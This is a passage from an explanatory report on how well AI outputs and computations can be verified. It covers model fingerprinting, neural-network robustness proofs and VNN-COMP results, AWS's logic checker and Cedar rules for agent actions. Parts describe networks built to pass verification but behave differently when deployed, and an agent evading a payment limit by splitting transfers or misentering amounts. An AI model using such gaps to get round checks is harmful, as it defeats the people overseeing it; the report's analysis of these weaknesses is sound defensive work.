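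That is good value for a few cents, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse a service of running the wrong model. If 50 of 1,000 services ran the wrong model, the test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 services that ran the right one. The test is less reliable when the trusted answers come from a different host. Of 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to run the same model, ten gave answers further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner doesn't accuse these hosts of fraud, because updated weights or openly declared quantisation could also explain the difference.

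Answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to an open Qwen model's answers as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. The test excludes models that always reason before answering. It examines a service as it runs today, so the bank can't use it to find out which model answered an alert last March.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What a successful check supports | Whom or what the checker must trust | Cost | Does the checker need the weights? |
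|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The stated model and settings produced a large batch of text | Its own reference copy, and a seed the provider could not pick to suit the answer | One pass over each checked text | Yes |
| Activation fingerprints | The stated model has processed this text | Its own reference copy | One pass, plus some extra data | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this output for this input | The cryptography, and that the commitment is to the right model | 41 to 50 times the normal running time in *Sable* | No |
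| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded the approved software | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever approved the software | About 20% on an H100 | No |
| IMMACULATE | The provider does not cheat regularly | That the provider can't recognise audits, and Intel in the prototype | About 1% or less overall | No |
| Single-token fingerprint | The service currently behaves like the stated model | The reference service | A few cents at most | No |

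A zero-knowledge proof made at the time of the decision would give the bank the strongest evidence about its disputed payment. It could show that the approved model received the alert, the customer's ordinary profile and a sanctions result of "no match", and answered "dismiss". None of the six methods can show whether "dismiss" was the right decision, because they check only the computation.

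## What does a proof about a neural network establish once the network is deployed?

Formal verification of a neural network proves properties of its answers, whereas other proofs show only that a stated model ran. Researchers have produced such verification proofs for small networks for nearly a decade. But the proofs describe a mathematical function, and the bank runs a program on a particular chip, whose outputs can differ from the function's.

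### The usual property

Most of this work concerns robustness. A neural network can change its answer after a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice. The robustness property rules this out near one chosen input. For an input x* and a distance ε, it requires that

label(x) = label(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

The distance is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. The colour values of an image run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets all the values change at the same time, each by up to two steps. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures, has 3,072 colour values, and more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ different images can lie within that distance of it. That is too many to test, so a guarantee that covers all of them requires a proof.

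### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the bank uses a tiny network to decide which alerts an investigator should review. The first input, x₁, measures how unusual the payment is, and the second, x₂, measures how well established the customer is. If the network's score is positive, the alert goes to an investigator.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = 2h₁ − h₂

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. For an alert with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, both h₁ and h₂ are 0.5, so the score is 0.5 and an investigator sees the case. The bank wants a proof that the score stays positive even if each measurement is off by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6].

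The quickest method carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time. The value of x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 also lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. This bound is inconclusive because the true minimum might be higher than −0.1.

The true lowest score is higher than the interval bound. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and no alert has both. An exact analysis uses the same inputs for h₁ and h₂. Neither ReLU receives a negative number in this region, so the score is 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Its lowest value is 0.9 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.1, which proves that every alert in the region goes to an investigator.

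A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it answers "true" every time the property is true. The interval method is sound because its range always contains the real one, but it is incomplete because it failed to prove a true property here. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete but not sound, because it may miss a counterexample and answer "true" when the property is false.

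Branch-and-bound makes a fast, sound method complete. If the interval bound is too weak for the whole region, the verifier splits the region and tries each part separately. In the bank's example, splitting the range of x₁ is enough.

| Range of x₁ | Interval bound on the score | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | at least −0.1 | Splits it in half |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | at least 0.1 | Accepts it |
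| 0.9 to 1.0 | at least 0 | Splits it again |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | at least 0.05 | Accepts it |
| 0.95 to 1.0 | at least 0.1 | Accepts it |

The three accepted parts cover the whole region, so the score is always positive.

A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as two cases. Each undecided neuron may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best tools reduce the number of splits by carrying formulas as well as ranges through the network, much as the exact analysis did. They still aren't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time on every network.

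### Certificates from repeated votes

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. This voting procedure is a new classifier, and its votes can change only gradually as the input moves. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then the same label wins for every input within a distance R:

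R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28. The distance is now the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Nobody can try every noisy copy, so the operator estimates p from a sample. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image get the label "truck", a standard calculation gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least about 0.90. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, moves each value by about 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

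Smoothing works with very large networks because it needs only their outputs. But each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 40,000 of them could include about 40 false ones. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the operator has to deploy the voting procedure and run the network many times for each decision.

### What verifiers have proved

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, to choose one of five advisories from five measurements of two aircraft. They wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. These properties cover whole ranges of flight situations, not just inputs close to one example.

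The first verifications took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so some of these networks break rules that their own designers wrote.

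In the competition, held every year since 2020, each tool must determine whether a given network has a given property. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate probably overstates how close the problem is to being solved, since a deliberately simple tool that the organisers entered settled 46% of the questions. α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

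Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It gave no wrong answers, while eight of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Agate had 955 such failures, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

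A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. The organisers can check a supposed counterexample by running it through the network. For a supposed proof, they usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a mistake only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two sets of questions help to test for false proofs. One has answers that its author knew in advance, and the other contains counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

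### Small networks and small regions

The networks in the competition range from about a hundred parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Do all points in a box around a sentence get the same class? |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advisory acceptable throughout a range of flight situations? |
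| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label stay the same if every colour value moves by up to 1/255? |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label stay the same if some or all of 150,528 values change? |

Qwen3-235B, the open language model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as the largest of these. Parameter counts can also overstate how hard the competition's networks are to verify. One network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide up its input region much more easily than that of a network that takes images.

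Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the competition are tiny. Their proposers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation because full-sized ones are too hard to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on the whole of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The method tries to certify that the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. But it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a factor of 1.5 had allowed some false certificates. The tests detected none with a factor of 2, which does not prove that none remain. Rewording a prompt also changes whole tokens, whose numerical representations are usually much further apart than 0.002.

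The proven regions can be very small even for simpler networks. One set of questions in the competition is about whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves. Its proposers give the example of a movement of 0.00001 metres, less than the width of a human hair.

Accuracy is lower when proofs cover larger regions. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that the label holds everywhere within the radius.

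| Test set and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A company that required the 8/255 guarantee would therefore use a network that mislabels more than four in ten ordinary pictures. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the verifier, which ran out of time after 1,000 seconds without an answer in 2,994 of 60,000 attempts on the six networks.

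### From the ideal network to the running one

The proof that the bank's score is at least 0.1 used exact arithmetic. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, and their sum can depend on the order in which they are added. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the ideal network, calculated with real numbers, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program could produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, and they know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations can vary.

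To show that this matters, they built networks that passed verification and then behaved differently when deployed. They started with a network that reads handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. The altered versions labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11% in others. One version, on the same GPU with the same software, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

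Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on four altered networks. Every set-up missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks, and six missed it in three. In one network, the hidden behaviour never appeared in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They still count that network because a permissible order of operations would trigger the behaviour, and a sound verifier should cover every such order. A more precise verifier wouldn't solve the problem, since it would only describe the ideal network more accurately.

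Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found a related weakness in networks that nobody had tampered with. They looked for images on which a robust classifier only just satisfied the robustness property, so that a rounding error could change the result. For each of five ways of computing the same operation, on CPUs and GPUs, they found an image that the verifier had reported as safe and a second image within the permitted distance that got a different label. They also proved that such borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust on some input and doesn't give every input the same label.

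How much this should worry the bank depends on where its network came from. If its own staff trained the tiny network in good faith, the proven margin of 0.1 is far larger than any rounding error. Even BF16, with its two or three significant digits, would shift the score by less than 0.02. Larger networks accumulate more rounding error, but those trained in good faith are at risk mainly near the boundary between two answers. If the bank bought the network from a supplier it doesn't trust, a large margin offers little protection, because the supplier could have designed the network so that its deployed behaviour differs from the ideal by any amount.

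The competition's organisers faced the same problem when they judged counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers don't use the result to overrule another tool's proof. They acknowledge that a borderline case could still give a different result with other software.

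### One definition for the proof and the program

Besides rounding, file conversion can make the verified network differ from the one that runs. An engineer typically writes a network in the programming framework PyTorch, converts it to an exchange format called ONNX, and gives the converted file to a verifier. The conversion can change details such as how the software pads the edges of an image. In *TORCHLEAN* (2026), George, Cruden and colleagues write that a certificate for the wrong padding "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

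TorchLean lets engineers define a network once, inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs with a small trusted core. It can then interpret that definition using exact real numbers for theorems, ranges for bounds, and 32-bit floating-point numbers, specified bit by bit, for execution. TorchLean includes a proof that this bit-level arithmetic agrees with a mathematical model of rounding as long as no number becomes too large to store. An outside verifier can still find a proof, which Lean then checks.

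The proof doesn't cover the fast GPU kernels used in practice, so engineers have to test or assume that these match the definition. The alternative is to run the bit-level arithmetic, but in one experiment with a controller, a step that took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took about 1,212 seconds this way, roughly 80,000 times as long.

The results so far are also small in scale. On 30 questions about a digit-reading network, the best method that ran entirely in Lean produced proofs for 6, while an outside verifier reported proofs for 13. George and colleagues count the outside results only if Lean can check them. Even the 6 relied on Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's trusted core can't reason about. TorchLean's main contribution is therefore stating each remaining assumption openly, so a buyer can ask who has checked it.

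### How to close the numerical gap

Engineers have several ways to make a proof apply to the program that runs, and they can combine them.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order. If a program stores every value as a whole number of thousandths, the total of a list is the same in any order, as long as the total isn't too large to store. Szász and colleagues identify this as a way to achieve practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks for the same reason. The bank would have to verify and deploy the quantised version, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

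Verified numerics keeps floating point but adds the worst possible rounding error to the bounds. This is fairly easy if the order of operations is known. It is much harder if the order can vary, because the verifier then has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method exists for finding that order.

A pinned environment avoids that search. The operator fixes the software, hardware and order of operations, and the verifier follows the same order with the same precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds then hold for the deployed calculation. Batch-invariant kernels, which engineers developed to make reruns identical, already provide much of what this requires. The bank would have to repeat the proof after any update that changes the arithmetic. It could use hardware attestation to show that its server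 had loaded the approved version.

All of this looks achievable with existing techniques for a network the size of ACAS Xu. A bank that sends its alerts to a hosted language model can't do any of it, because the provider controls the arithmetic and no verifier can handle a network that large.

### What a perfect proof would still leave out

Suppose the bank has closed the numerical gap for its tiny network. An alert then arrives with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.65, just outside the proven region. The score is 0.9 − 1.95 + 1 = −0.05, so no investigator sees it. The proof is still correct because it doesn't cover this alert. The bank can't extend the proof to include this alert, because the property is false there.

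This is part of the specification gap, the difference between the proved property and the behaviour people want. Another part remains because robustness requires only that nearby inputs get the same label. If a network mistakes a lorry for a ship, a proof of robustness can establish that it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

Researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes than small shifts in colour. In one set of problems in the competition, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the task is to determine whether the classifier reads all of them correctly. These changes are closer to the variation in real handwriting, but the proof covers only the versions that the second network can generate. If that network draws slanted digits badly, the classifier may still fail on real ones.

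Control systems are the most favourable case, because engineers can often list the relevant quantities and their limits. In some of the competition's problems, a safety property must hold for every state within the system's limits, not just near one example. The proof still needs a description of how the machine moves. In one benchmark, a small network models the physics of a drone, so the guarantee applies to a drone that moves as this network predicts. Engineers can at least compare those predictions with test flights.

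Language is much harder to specify. The safeNLP questions concern two small classifiers, one of which should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its developers took each such question, used software to produce variations with the same meaning, and turned them all into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained those lists, and verifiers try to prove that every point in it gets the right class. A user may phrase the question in a way that the software never produced, and its numbers may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

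The second classifier deals with questions to medical chatbots, which people worry will give harmful advice. Nobody has a formula that separates harmful advice from good advice for every patient. Developers can prove that a classifier treats similar questions alike, or that certain questions always go to a doctor. To prove that the advice is never harmful, they would first have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check, and any mistake in that definition would carry over into the proof.

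## Can a logic checker make a language model's answer provably correct?

Verifiers can't handle networks as large as language models, so some companies check the model's answers instead. Automated Reasoning checks, a product of Amazon's cloud division AWS, compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. In December 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a copy of an AWS article, promises to turn AI-generated decisions into "provably correct, auditable results".

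### From a sentence to a verdict

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how the product works. Language models first turn the company's policy document into variables and formal rules, which the company's experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then compares the claims with the rules.

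Suppose a staff handbook states that "staff with 12 months' service may take leave". The rule becomes:

service ≥ 12 months ⇒ may take leave

In October 2026 an employee writes, "I started last March. Can I take leave?" The chatbot says yes. If she means March 2025, she has 19 months' service. To test the chatbot's answer, the solver combines the rule, the 19 months and the opposite of the answer, "may not take leave". These can't all be true, so the answer follows from the rule and her 19 months' service.

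If she means March 2026, she has only 7 months' service, so the rule as written doesn't cover her and is consistent with both yes and no. The solver can reject the chatbot's answer only if the policy also contains the reverse rule, that nobody with less than 12 months' service may take leave. That rule is probably intended, but the handbook doesn't state it.

| Translation of "last March" | Rules in the policy | Verdict on "yes, you can take leave" |
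|---|---|---|
| 19 months' service | As written | Valid |
| 7 months' service | As written | Undetermined (AWS calls this "satisfiable") |
| 7 months' service | With the reverse rule added | Invalid |

The solver's deduction is exact, and it always gives the same verdict on the same formulas unless it times out. But it can't detect a wrong number in the translation. If the employee started in March 2026 and the translation incorrectly has 19 months, the proof will be valid but won't apply to that employee.

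AWS acknowledges that the translation "may contain errors" and that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is right. If the translation is right 95% of the time, up to 5% of verdicts rest on a valid proof of the wrong statement. The share of wrong verdicts may be lower, because some mistranslations, such as writing 20 months instead of 19 for the employee, don't change the result.

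The solver can still find things that a language model misses. An, Bayless and colleagues give an example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a technical paper on the product. A pensioner has $35.40 and wants to visit a park. The ordinary price, with a senior discount and tax, is $35.75, so a chatbot says the pensioner can't afford it. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed with the chatbot. The solver found that the pensioner could buy credits at a reduced rate and get in for $35.34.

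Even this result depends on how the park's policy is translated into logic. The policy adds a 10% tax to "the final expense", and the formal version applies it to what the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the admission fee before credits, using credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be correct.

### What the 99% measures

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), published at the time, gave no dataset or method for the 99% figure. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) worded the claim as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which sounds as if the product recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers. AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock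 Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

In November 2025, the company's researchers published a more specific claim, "soundness" above 99%, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). The version by An and colleagues defines soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. This is a measured rate, so it does not provide the guarantee that a sound verifier gives.

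They tested the product on questions about 59 policy documents from a public dataset. They kept 377 correct answers and made most of the incorrect ones by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. They ran each of the resulting 563 cases three times because the language models' output can vary. Nobody had corrected the automatically generated rules.

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
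|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131 decisions) | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers (558 decisions) | 10 | 548 |

The product wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%. The 962 correct answers it did not approve include undetermined and untranslatable ones, as well as any it wrongly called invalid.

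A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues accept that a checker can score higher by approving fewer answers, so they also report the share of correct answers approved. They argue that a company running a chatbot mainly wants to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. A customer who has received an approved answer would probably rather know how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or 5.6%.

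That figure would be lower for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes than the test answers contained, since a third of them were incorrect. Suppose a bank's chatbot is right 95% of the time and the product's detection rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 answers, the product would approve about 1,420 correct ones and 9 incorrect ones, so 0.6% of the approved answers would be wrong. It would also withhold approval from about 8,080 correct answers, which the bank would have to revise, pass to staff or send without approval.

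The researchers acknowledge that real mistakes may be harder to detect than the artificial ones in the test. Their altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. No independent test of the product seems to have been published.

### Whether agreement makes translation reliable

To reduce translation errors, the product has several models translate the same text, and the solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. In the test, the product approved an answer only if the translations from all three models agreed. Three models would seldom make the same mistake if their errors were unrelated, but they may well tend to misread a phrase like "last March" in the same way.

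Requiring agreement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169, so the share of approved answers that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the policy's rules, which are the same for all three translations.

The researchers also tested a panel of three language-model judges without a solver. When all three judges had to agree, they approved 366 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones, about the same proportion as the product with a single translation. So on this dataset, the logic itself did not make approvals much more reliable. But the product does give a reviewer more to examine, because it returns the premises, the rules it used and, for an undetermined answer, one situation where the answer is true and one where it is false.

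Other research suggests that agreement is useful but fallible. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, studied how to translate security requirements for AWS's own cloud. For 5 of the 20 requirements that experts had judged, the most common translation was unsafe, meaning it would allow something the requirement forbids. For example, a translator could read "all requests must be authenticated" as requiring either any valid credential or a particular kind of certificate. In its own test, AWS's product required all three models to agree, so this figure doesn't apply to it directly.

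Acar and Goldweber's own method arranges the candidate translations from strict to permissive. A language model then judges, step by step, whether the extra cases that a looser version allows still meet the requirement. All 20 selections were safe, but Acar and Goldweber confirmed at least 3 unsafe ones among 152 further statements.

Another approach is to translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett developed this method for Texas statutes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They treat agreement as evidence of a faithful translation, not as proof. The method can fail if both translations into logic contain the same mistake.

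A correct verdict from a logic checker doesn't prove that the text was translated into logic correctly. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 machine translations, of which 260 gave the expected verdict but differed in meaning from the reference translation. That share depends on how they assembled the collection, so it isn't an error rate for products in use. They also tested methods for telling the faulty translations from the good ones, scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Voting among five translations scored 0.863, and a model trained for the purpose scored 0.961. On a smaller set, translating back and forth scored only 0.578. All these scores measure agreement with a reference formula, which may itself misrepresent what the writer meant.

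A company that tests its rules has the same problem. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests. If none of the tests of the leave policy involves an employee with exactly 12 months' service, both "12 months or more" and "more than 12 months" will pass.

### What experts can correct

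People can find some of these errors by reading the rules. An and colleagues describe a check of an airline's refund policy. The policy says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, which contradicted the rule for the exceptions. The product flagged the contradiction, and people could correct it.

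The policy also offered a possible refund after a five-hour delay but did not make clear whether passengers who had travelled anyway could claim it. A translator cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the airline has to decide what its rule is.

Revising the rules took several hours of human work. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test is small, and the team had used about two thirds of the questions while revising the rules. Larger documents take much more effort, and one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

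A company can also have a language model rewrite an answer until the product approves it. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the approval rate from 9% to 46%. These rates count the product's own approvals, and each rewrite gives an incorrect answer another chance to pass.

### What a valid verdict leaves out

A valid verdict covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the product might return a valid verdict. It may list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but it doesn't block anything. The company using it has to write software that checks for the warning and acts on it.

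Even an answer that has been fully translated into logic can mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people often infer more from a statement than it logically implies. If a company has staff with 12 months' service and all of them may take leave, it follows that "some staff with 12 months' service may take leave", but an employee who hears this will probably conclude that others may not.

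### Rules on actions

A company can avoid translating free text by applying its rules to an agent's actions. An agent's tool calls are structured requests, with named fields such as an amount and an account number. AWS offers a service that checks these requests against rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. The service has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

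The bank could use Cedar to forbid any payment of €10,000 or more without a compliance officer's approval. The €40,000 payment to the sanctioned man's company would then have needed that approval, however anyone had spelled his name. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* states that Cedar always gives the same decision for identical requests and refuses any request that no rule permits. Cedar doesn't have to interpret the agent's arguments for an action, unlike the language-model gate in Khatchadourian's banking tests.

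Because Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, a program can analyse a set of rules for every possible request. AWS gives the example of a shop that lets its agent discount orders of 50 items or more, except limited editions. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule prohibited, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis detects that the new rules are more permissive.

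This guarantee is stronger than a valid verdict on a chatbot's answer, but narrower. It covers only the information in requests that pass through the checkpoint, and the agent fills in many of the fields itself. If it enters €4,000 instead of €40,000, the rule allows the payment, but the payment system sends only €4,000. There is no such safeguard for a field that only describes the payment, such as its purpose. The officer's approval should therefore come from a signed record that the model can't write. The agent could also split €40,000 into eight payments of €5,000, and each would pass unless the bank's software added the running total to the request.

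Writing the rules can still involve translation. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in English and uses a language model to translate it into the policy language Cedar. Automated analysis can detect a rule that no request could satisfy, but not a limit of €100,000 where the administrator meant €10,000. However, this translation happens before the agent runs, and a person can read the resulting short rule.

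### Which part can be repeated

Neither product makes the language model's own output reproducible. If the employee asks about leave again, the chatbot may word its answer differently, and the translators may give a different number of months. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which describes a system that combines a language model with a deterministic logic engine, similarly notes that two runs may formalise the same request differently.

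An auditor can repeat the check years later if the company stores the translated premises and claims with the exact version of the rules. Running a solver on them should give the same verdict. For a Cedar rule, the auditor needs the request, the rules and any outside facts used in the decision, such as the officer's approval.

Repeating the check will not reveal that the employee started in March 2026 rather than March 2025. She could correct the error if the chatbot showed her the premise before relying on it. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* suggests asking the user when the models' translations disagree, but if all the models wrote 19 months, she would not be asked. A company could instead have its chatbot ask every time: "You have worked here for 19 months. Is that right?"

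## Can a proof be turned into a failure rate?

A bank that pays for verified software will want to know how much less often it fails. A proof can't give that figure, because it rules out one kind of failure under stated assumptions but doesn't show how common that failure was before or how often the assumptions hold in practice. Evidence for both has to come from experience, and verified programs have been in use long enough for researchers to have studied their bugs.

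### Where verified programs failed

Companies often keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on each change, which is hard to implement correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs.

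| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, mostly unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| The verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program was correct |

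IronFleet's server filtered out repeated requests, but the program still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable the filter. In a bank's system, a mistake like that could send the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers did not count this as a bug, because they had not set out to prove that the server filtered repeated requests.

The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none. For comparison, they sampled 555 bug reports from one year of four unverified systems in real use. Twelve of the reports concerned the protocol, with at least one from each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals of 16 and 555, because the unverified systems are much larger products with many users. Still, the absence of known protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked where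 they applied. A proved component can break its specification only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

An earlier paper, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a chip. The researchers generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from at least one valid program.

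Yang and colleagues found bugs in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. One version of CompCert produced code that treated "−1 is no greater than 1" as false. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified part that first processes the source code. Two more bugs arose because the mathematical description of one type of chip left out a limit on the size of a number. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle stages, which its developers had proved correct.

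CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the first stage, partly in response to these reports. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they tested that they couldn't get to produce wrong code.

### A bug underneath the proof

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that Kim Morrison wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, in about two months, using about 660 sessions of the AI programming agent Claude Code. The library's main theorem, which the proof checker Lean has verified, states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

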